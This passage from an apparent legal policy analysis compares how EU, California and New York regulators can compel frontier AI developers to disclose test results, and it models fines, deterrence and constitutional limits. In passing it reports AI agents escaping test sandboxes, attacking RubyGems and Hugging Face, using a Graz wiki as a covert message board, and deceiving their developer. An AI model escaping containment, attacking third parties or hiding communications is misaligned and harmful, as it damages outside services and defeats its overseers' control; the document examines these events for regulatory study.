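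A company that builds products on a model might also find in its own records that the model answers questions the developer says it refuses. Those records are good evidence because the developer has no control over them. But the company must give its name when it complains to the European Commission, and few companies will want to accuse a supplier they cannot easily replace. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the developer can read the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it.

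Among outsiders, only companies that build products on a model have a formal channel for complaining about it. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone but does not cover the duties of model developers. A company attacked by an AI agent could still write to the Commission, but it could use the formal channel only if it also built a product on the model behind the agent.

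According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The second ground would cover a developer that had understated its training compute to stay below the threshold. The alert may include information that the panel gathered itself, and sending it requires the support of 31 of the panel's 60 current members. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

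Officials sometimes learn of incidents from people who have no role under the Act. On 11 September, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software library service, in May (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A few days earlier, OpenAI had publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. The date matters because developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew weeks before the public did.

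### What counts as a false statement

SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about their compliance with their own framework. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The California State Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill.

Suppose the developer announced that its model cannot help with a weapon because the version trained to refuse had turned down all 50 requests. The announcement may be false and the managers may have believed it, but they would still have to show that their belief was reasonable. If a biologist on the staff had warned them in writing that 50 refusals proved nothing, the Attorney General would have a good case, provided he obtained the message.

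Article 101 of the EU AI Act covers incorrect, incomplete and misleading answers, whether the developer gave them intentionally or negligently. California's standard is similar, since the unreasonable mistakes it penalizes are roughly negligent ones. The more important difference is that the Commission asks specific questions, so it can fine a developer whose careless search missed a folder of logs. In California, the developer decides what its summary will contain, and the Attorney General would have to argue that an omission made the summary misleading.

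California bans both large and smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* mentions only large developers. A smaller company that lied about a weapons test would break the law but owe nothing under that clause.

### The EU's maximum fines

Published accounts disagree on what it costs to refuse or mislead the Commission. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access to a model, and 3% for other breaches. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, mentions only 3% or €15 million. The consolidated text of Article 101, which the European Commission publishes, supports the second account. It sets one maximum, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that:

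- breaks the Act's rules on models;
- fails to answer a request under Article 91, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- fails to give access for an evaluation under Article 92;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

The lower figure probably comes from Article 99. A chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that this article sets a maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities or the bodies that certify products. The Digital Omnibus, whose text is on EUR-Lex, extended this maximum to misleading answers about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to $200 million for a misleading answer about its chatbot, and up to $600 million for the same answer about the underlying model.

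For AI systems, the AI Office can impose a daily payment of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company answers a formal information request or admits inspectors. For the same developer, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day. The Office seems to lack this power for models. Article 101 mentions such payments in its rules for setting the amount of a penalty, but it does not expressly authorise them or give a rate. A developer that withholds a model therefore faces a single large fine, though the Commission could presumably make a new request and fine it again.

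Actual fines may be much lower than the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the developer has made, including under the Code of Practice, and it must keep the fine proportionate.

### From preliminary findings to a fine

The AI Office would probably talk to the developer first. According to Wilson Sonsini, it has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. If the Commission then seeks a fine, Article 101 and Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 set out the procedure.

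1. The Commission opens proceedings. It may already have requested documents or tested the model by then.
2. It sends the developer its preliminary findings.
3. The developer can ask to see the file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file, but may not share it with the company.
4. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
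5. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case.
6. If the developer appeals, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission may reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It has five years from the date of the conduct to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation, including a request for documents, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years, though court proceedings can extend that limit. A developer that gave a false answer in December 2026 could therefore still be fined in 2036.

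### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its turnover. The Commission may hold a dialogue with the developer before making a request. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action.

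In the opening case, if the Commission learned from leaked logs that a weapons test was false, it might have to test the model itself before it could ask for better safeguards. The clause on compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not Article 55, which contains the duty to test for systemic risks. The clause on reducing risk applies only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. The clause on withdrawal has no condition beyond "necessary and appropriate", but a developer could reasonably object that withdrawal, as the harshest measure, should not be the easiest to order.

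Commission officials present withdrawal as a last resort. Cornelißen reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, that a recall was possible, but only "in extreme cases and where necessary".

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. In the opening case, an engineer's copy of the June results might be enough.

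A developer would have some grounds to challenge such an interim order. The Act does not mention interim measures against models. The Commission added this power in a regulation that was supposed to settle the details of evaluations and fining proceedings. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. The Commission could avoid part of this problem by requesting the same restriction under Article 93.

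### Penalties in California and New York

California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is. The maximum in the original bill was $10 million.

New York's legislature made a similar reduction. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. A company that operates a frontier model without a current disclosure statement can also face a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees it owes to the new office. Private individuals cannot sue under the New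 York law.

The table shows what these maximums mean for a large developer that makes a false statement.

| Law | Maximum | Amount at $20 billion turnover | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 3% |
| EU AI Act, systems the AI Office supervises | 1% or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | $200 million | 1% |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $3 million | 0.015% |
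| New York, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | 0.005% |
| California, each violation | $1 million | $1 million | 0.005% |

A company of this size takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

### When a lie pays

A developer that cared only about money would compare what it gains from a falsehood, G, with what it expects to lose. If p is the chance that an authority discovers the falsehood, proves it and imposes a penalty, and F is the size of the penalty, the falsehood pays when:

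G > p × F

Suppose an honest report on the weapons test would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $50 million. The next table gives the expected penalty, p × F, for different values of p.

| Chance of a penalty (p) | California, F = $1 million | EU, F = $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $600,000 |
| 2% | $20,000 | $12 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| 30% | $300,000 | $180 million |

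In California, the lie would be profitable even if the state were certain to catch it, because the penalty is only a fiftieth of the gain. In the EU, it would be profitable only if the probability of being caught, p, were below 50/600, or about 8%.

Raising the fine helps little when p is close to zero. If p is 0.1%, a maximum fine ten times higher (30% of turnover) would bring the expected penalty to only $6 million. Raising p to 10% under the current maximum would bring it to $60 million, which is more than the lie is worth.

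Powers to check a developer's statements raise p, the chance that a lie is discovered. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an employee reports the lie, a 10% chance that officials notice it in the raw outputs, and a 30% chance that their own test of the model exposes it. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 40%. If discovery leads to the maximum fine, the expected penalty is about $240 million. The chance of discovery may be higher in practice, because an engineer who reports the lie can also tell officials which log to request.

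This assumes that officials use their powers. If the AI Office has enough staff to test only one model in five, the chance that a test exposes this lie falls from 30% to 6%, and the combined chance falls from 40% to about 20%. A developer that expects no tests will ignore the power to test, however wide it is.

Because the EU sets the same maximum fine for refusals and false statements, a developer with something to hide can do better by lying than by refusing. A refusal is visible, so the developer risks nearly the full $600 million, while a lie with a 10% chance of discovery costs $60 million on average. The Commission must consider gravity when it sets a fine, so it can reduce this advantage by reserving the largest fines for deliberate lies. It can't remove the advantage that way, because it can't fine a lie that nobody discovers.

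An EU merger case shows how such a calculation can turn out. When Facebook bought WhatsApp for about $19 billion in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link them. The Commission found that automatic matching had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In 2017 it fined the company €110 million for giving misleading information but did not undo the merger. The company's own announcement exposed the problem, and a developer hiding a bad test result would have no reason to make one.

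### What the calculation leaves out

If the developer made the same false claim in a transparency report and four quarterly summaries, California could seek $5 million for the five statements. New York could seek $13 million if a court treated the last four as later violations. Both amounts are far below the $50 million gain. California's general consumer law could allow a much larger penalty, because it sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation and gives courts some freedom in counting violations. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion, but the state would first have to connect the safety claim to those customers.

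Losing access to a market can cost more than any fine. If European customers bring in a fifth of the developer's turnover, six months off the EU market would cost it $2 billion in sales, over three times the maximum fine. The strength of this threat depends on the Commission's willingness to carry it out. A withdrawal would also hurt European companies that had built products on the model, and they would probably protest.

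A developer may also fear for its reputation, particularly if it sells to banks, hospitals or governments. Such a developer has more to lose if a lie is discovered, but also more to gain from lying, because an honest report of a dangerous result could frighten away the same customers. Reputation suffers only if someone discovers the lie, so concern for it does not make up for a low probability of detection (p).

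A fine has less effect the later it comes. The Digital Services Act is the closest guide to how long EU cases take. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine within the first year. The Commission sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. An AI developer might have replaced its model several times in that period. However, according to Christoph, platforms began to take their duties more seriously well before any fine, once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

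Fast growth can raise the maximum fine while a case is running. The maximum depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which in EU competition cases means the year before the decision. If a developer's turnover rose from $20 billion to $80 billion during the case, the maximum would rise from $600 million to $2.4 billion.

Finally, the EU and state fines fall on the company, so a manager whose bonus depends on the release date may gain from a lie that costs shareholders money. Under US federal law, the manager can be punished personally. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. This could apply to false answers in the FTC's current investigation, but not to a false summary that a developer sends only to a state office. Wilfully refusing to comply with section 705 of the Defense Production Act can also lead to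 prison.

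## Legal limits on what can be demanded and from whom

An authority can punish a developer for refusing a demand only if the demand was lawful. Developers can argue that a demand is unlawful because the law does not yet cover an unreleased model, the company is outside the authority's territory, or the demand infringes a constitutional or fundamental right. American states also face federal attempts to override their AI laws.

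### Models in testing or used only inside the company

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. EU lawmakers wanted to regulate products without obstructing research.

The first exclusion became important in 2026 because the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly does not apply to testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. According to Bot Mutiny, he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of models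 already on the market. He considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission takes a broader view, counting a model's life from the start of the main training run. The Act's recitals describe risk management as continuing throughout a model's lifecycle. Article 52 can also impose a duty before release, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold.

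In October, however, a Commission official took a narrower position on enforcement, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests this reading could lead to the first court battles between the Commission and the companies.

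A weakness in the official's argument is that Article 2(8) depends on when an activity takes place and does not mention its effects. Under the paragraph's last sentence, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could rely on this because the agents ended up on a real company's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside one.

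The Commission may have a better argument based on which models took part. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a commentary by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that OpenAI identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more capable pre-release model". This implies that Sol was already on the market, in which case its tests did not take place before release. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model carried out most of the attack. HSF Kramer thinks such incidents could trigger the duty to report if the consequences were serious enough. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

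In the weapons test example from the opening section, the exclusion would probably only delay a check. Once the developer releases the model in the EU, it must be able to show that it evaluated the model properly, so the Commission can ask for the June results even if the release came in September. The Commission may never be entitled to ask for those results if the developer never releases the model.

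*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes it as an open question whether the Act covers models that only the developer's staff use. Companies may use a model this way for months, and the paper notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. The Act's definition of "putting into service" supports covering such models because it includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. For models, however, recital 97 points to an exception under which a developer's own model should not count as on the market if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

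A developer might use an unreleased model to write most of the code for its next commercial model. The Commission could argue that this use is essential to the commercial model. The developer could respond that it is research and development, which Article 2 excludes.

The American state laws avoid much of this dispute. California's SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a frontier model, and all three states expressly require information about internal use. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the version of New York's act signed in December 2025 applied to developers that made their models available to New York residents. The 2026 amendments added the requirement to provide summaries of risk from internal use.

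| Stage | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the systemic-risk threshold | Safety framework covers the security of unreleased weights |
| Testing before release | Excluded, with a dispute over escapes | No general exclusion, but a narrow list of reportable incidents |
| Use by the developer's staff | Disputed | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
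| Release | Full duties for general-purpose models | Transparency report |

The states' narrow definitions of an incident could exclude an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If nobody was hurt, the attack could qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, because OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. But OpenAI could still dispute whether the deception showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

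Older laws on data and cybersecurity have no exclusion for AI tests. HSF Kramer explains that EU law requires a victim of an AI agent to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. Companies covered by the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive must also send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. These reports give officials evidence from the victim rather than the developer, although the victim may not know which model attacked it.

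### Developers whose staff and records are in the United States

The AI Act also covers developers based outside the EU. Under Article 54, such a developer must appoint an authorised representative inside the EU before placing a model on its market, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative must:

- verify that the developer has prepared the technical documentation and met its other duties;
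- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release;
- supply the AI Office with the information needed to show compliance, on a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the Office when it takes action concerning the model.

Officials can compare the representative's copy of the documentation with later answers from the developer's headquarters. But the copy contains only documents the developer prepared. The representative need not hold the model weights or the raw outputs of a weapons test, and could be a small firm with no access to either.

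If a representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking its duties, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This could be a useful warning because it doesn't come from the developer, but the developer pays the representative and decides how much to tell it. A careless representative also cannot be fined under Article 101, which applies only to developers.

If a developer in San Francisco refuses the Commission's demand for the raw outputs, EU officials have no authority to seize them there. The Commission can fine the company and collect the fine through the courts of EU countries, perhaps from the company's European bank accounts. American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' fines, so the Commission would have difficulty collecting from a company with few assets in Europe.

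The Commission might be able to ask an American court for the evidence. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1782, lets district courts order people in their district to provide testimony or documents for use in a foreign or international tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Commission could count as such a tribunal in a competition case. But judges can refuse, and the Commission opposed that use of the statute in *Intel*. It would probably turn to an American court only if its own powers had failed.

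Market access gives the EU more leverage. A developer that refuses a demand may lose its European customers, but it can also choose to leave the market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a multimodal model from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models do not apply to a model that nobody places on the EU market, so a developer that left would also deprive the Commission of information about that model.

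Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how the Act might cover some companies that keep a system abroad. The Act applies to AI systems whose output people use in the EU, so it might apply if a developer ran an internal system in California and gave its output to staff in Dublin. The developer would then have to follow the rules for AI systems, but officials would not gain access to its American servers. A court might also hesitate to apply product rules just because an engineer in Dublin had read a report that the system wrote.

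California has easier access to OpenAI and Anthropic than the EU does because both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco. A state judge can order the people who hold the test logs to produce them. However, California's AI law gives officials fewer rights to demand evidence than EU law does.

### Searches and the US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that the city could not punish a warehouse owner for refusing to let a fire inspector in without a warrant. In a companion case, it held that officials can get an inspection warrant without suspecting the particular owner, if they follow reasonable standards for choosing what to inspect.

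The legal standard for document demands is lower. Under *See*, a demand must be limited in scope, relevant and specific enough that complying is not unreasonably burdensome, and the company must be able to challenge it before facing a penalty. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about FTC special reports, the Court held that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. A company cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment to withhold records that incriminate it, although an employee may refuse to give self-incriminating testimony.

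The Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a junkyard that police searched for stolen car parts. The Court set three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

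These conditions apply only to closely regulated industries, and *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) makes it harder to show that frontier AI is one. The Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. AI developers have much less history of government inspection than any of these. If frontier AI did qualify, a legislature could argue that it meets the conditions, because a model that helps build weapons is more dangerous than a junkyard and a developer could delete logs while officials waited for a judge.

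Officials therefore probably could not demand that a developer hand over its weights on the spot. A law that let the company challenge the demand in court before complying would be much more likely to be upheld. Officials could still make surprise visits, because a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company. *Patel* also allows police who reasonably suspect tampering to guard a hotel register until the hearing. A similar rule for server logs would need technical safeguards, since an employee could delete the logs remotely.

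### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about the terms of a service, provided the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law requiring certain pregnancy clinics to provide notices about state-funded abortions, because the notices did not concern the clinics' own services and the subject was controversial.

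*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI reporting. California had required social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and other categories, and how they moderated them. A federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on contested subjects. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court found a similar problem with requiring companies to write reports for the state on possible harm to children, so keeping a report confidential does not remove the objection.

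A developer could use these rulings against SB 53 by arguing that catastrophic risk is a contested idea and that the state is forcing it to publish opinions about it. California could answer that it asks the company to describe its own product, tests and safeguards. This answer seems strong for test results but weaker for parts of the framework that require judgement, such as the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous.

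Elon Musk's company xAI has raised such objections in two lawsuits. On 9 April 2026, it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. The law also required developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce such discrimination. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI called those disclosures compelled speech. The state replaced the law in May before any court ruled on the argument, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat SB 53.

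xAI had already sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. That ruling helps states that require factual disclosures, but it did not settle the case.

An order for the raw outputs of the weapons test would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a duty to write a report, because the company would hand over existing records without having to express a view on them. The same is true of an order for model weights. The First Amendment is therefore a greater risk to requirements to publish frameworks than to the demands that let officials check those frameworks.

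### Trade secrets

The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given a federal agency health and safety data about its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing data Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978 and marked as trade secrets could count as a taking, because the law then guaranteed confidentiality. It found no taking for later data, because Monsanto had known the new disclosure rules when it applied to sell its products.

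A state that wants unredacted test results therefore has good reason to announce its rules before developers submit anything. It is also legally safer for officials to read the results in confidence. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists, even though the companies had advance notice. The decision is less of an obstacle to confidential inspection, because a secret keeps most of its value if only a few officials see it.

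Handing over model weights is especially risky because a leak could destroy much of their value, and the main remedy under *Monsanto* is compensation after the loss. Testing the weights on the developer's own machines would reduce the risk of a leak.

Neither US ruling creates a general right to keep trade secrets from investigators. The state laws' redaction clauses protect more than the Constitution requires, so a legislature could probably let officials see the unredacted text if it also required them to keep it confidential.

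### Self-incrimination, privilege and secrecy in the EU

EU law gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents even if they help prove a violation, but may not force a company to give answers that would amount to admitting one. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to a defence more generally, so the courts would probably apply a similar rule to AI Act cases that could lead to fines.

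Officials could still demand every output of the June weapons test and ask how many attempts staff had made. They would have more difficulty asking "Why did you decide not to carry out an adequate evaluation?", because the company could not answer without risking an admission that the evaluation was inadequate. The rule therefore protects the company from having to admit guilt much more than it protects its records. It would rarely block an order for weights, because they exist whether or not the company has broken the law.

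Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers. In EU competition cases, it covers advice from independent lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area, if the advice is connected with the client's defence. *Akzo Nobel* (2010) confirmed that it does not cover in-house lawyers. American law can protect communications with both in-house and outside counsel. If the AI Act follows the competition rules, the European Commission could read a memo that a developer's in-house lawyer in San Francisco wrote about a model test, even though the FTC might not be able to.

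The test logs would not become privileged just because an engineer emailed them to a lawyer. But a developer might have outside lawyers commission a new weapons-related test of a model, then claim that the results are part of the lawyers' advice. EU courts protect preparatory documents only if the company created them exclusively to seek legal advice for its defence. Test results that the developer also used to decide whether to release the model would probably not qualify.

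Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must secure it against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer cannot refuse a lawful request just because the answer is secret. But it could object that officials have asked for more than they need, or could answer their question without taking a copy.

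These duties make it easier to justify giving officials sensitive evidence. However, outside researchers could rarely check the officials' conclusions, as is also the case under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule known as pre-emption. Congress has not passed a statute that pre-empts the states' frontier AI laws, but the Trump administration has tried to achieve part of the same result through lawsuits, funding conditions and agency statements.

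President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off certain federal broadband money for states whose rules the administration considers "onerous". The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws whose disclosure or reporting duties might violate the First Amendment, which makes SB 53 and the RAISE Act obvious candidates for review. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws.

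The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the founding memo lists three grounds for challenging a state law: that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules, or is otherwise unlawful. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force does not by itself override a state law or change what developers must do. The department would first have to persuade a court.

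On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. Its proposed position is that a law like Colorado's original AI Act is pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC lacks the power to pre-empt state law. EPIC has the stronger argument about the statement's immediate effect, because a policy statement does not bind state courts. A judge could still find the FTC's reasoning persuasive in a later lawsuit.

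No company or federal agency appears to have sued to block SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The closest case is xAI's suit against Colorado, which the Justice Department joined on 24 April, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. The department argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent some forms of discrimination but allowed others. That argument is of little use against laws on safety reports, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

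xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders, because its law covered systems that affected even one resident. A developer could say the same about SB 53. However, the Supreme Court weakened this kind of objection in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which farmers raised in other states. California also has an obvious connection with developers based there.

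Congress could settle the question, but has repeatedly failed to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Another attempt to block state AI laws, in that year's defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

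In June a bipartisan House draft proposed a three-year block on state laws governing how developers build models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have given auditors full access to the largest developers' records, staff and systems. States would have given up their own reporting laws in return for stronger outside checks, but the audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

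The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and originally barred new state rules on reporting and audits too. Representative Trahan's November revision would allow those that are more protective than the federal rules. She has published a summary of the revision but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither chamber has passed the bill.

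The argument for one national rule is mainly about cost. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-empting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is also little help in judging the cost of the frontier laws, because California, New York and Illinois have already made most of their reporting duties alike.

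Trahan's approach would leave courts with the difficult question of what "more protective" means. Illinois, for example, requires a yearly audit but lets the developer redact the state's copy of the report. If a federal law gave officials the full report but required an audit only every two years, a judge would have to decide whether Illinois could keep its yearly audit.

Even the original FRONTIER Act would have preserved generally applicable state law. If Congress passed it in that form, California might lose some of the reports it receives under SB 53, but its Attorney General could probably still subpoena raw test outputs under the state's general investigative powers.

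## Which claims each power can check

A lawful demand helps officials only if it can produce evidence that would expose a false claim. A developer might claim that it trained a model below the legal compute threshold, that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that the weights are safe from theft, or that it has reported every serious incident. An invoice might be enough to check some claims, but for others officials would need to test the model or try to break into the company's computers.

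*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates verifying the uses of computing power that a developer has declared from verifying that it has no undeclared ones. The second task is usually harder, because officials can test a model they know about, but to rule out a secret training run they have to account for all the developer's computers.

### Training stayed below the threshold

Suppose a developer trained a model on 50,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and training used 40% of that capacity on average. The total is:

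50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

This total is 4% above the American threshold of 10^26, so a small error in any input could change whether the law applies. The total would fall below the threshold if the developer reported 48,000 chips, 57 days or 38% utilisation.

Officials can test some of these inputs more easily than others:

- Number of chips: a cloud company's invoices show how many chips the developer rented. If the developer owns them, officials can look at purchase records or count the chips.
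- Peak speed: manufacturers publish it, but it depends on the format in which the chip stores numbers. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format and 624 trillion in an 8-bit one, so a developer that uses the wrong figure could halve its total.
- Utilisation: the developer measures this itself. Training logs often record how fast the model processed data, which lets an engineer recalculate it.
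- Duration: job logs show when each run started and stopped. The developer might leave out later fine-tuning, which the state laws count.

Invoices also set an upper limit on computation. A company that rented only these chips could have performed at most about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 60 days at full speed. If the invoices show 72 million chip-hours (50,000 chips for 1,440 hours) but the job logs cover only 60 million, officials can ask about the other 12 million. The chips may have been idle or under repair during those hours, but at 40% utilisation they could have performed about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's threshold of 10^25.

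Article 91 lets the European Commission request invoices and logs from the developer, but not from the cloud company. American officials can demand records from the cloud company too, because section 705 of the Defense Production Act covers any person and the FTC can send civil investigative demands to third parties. A regular duty to report would be simpler than individual requests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a proposal for cloud companies to report how much computing power each developer uses, so that regulators can find models above a threshold without first suspecting a particular developer.

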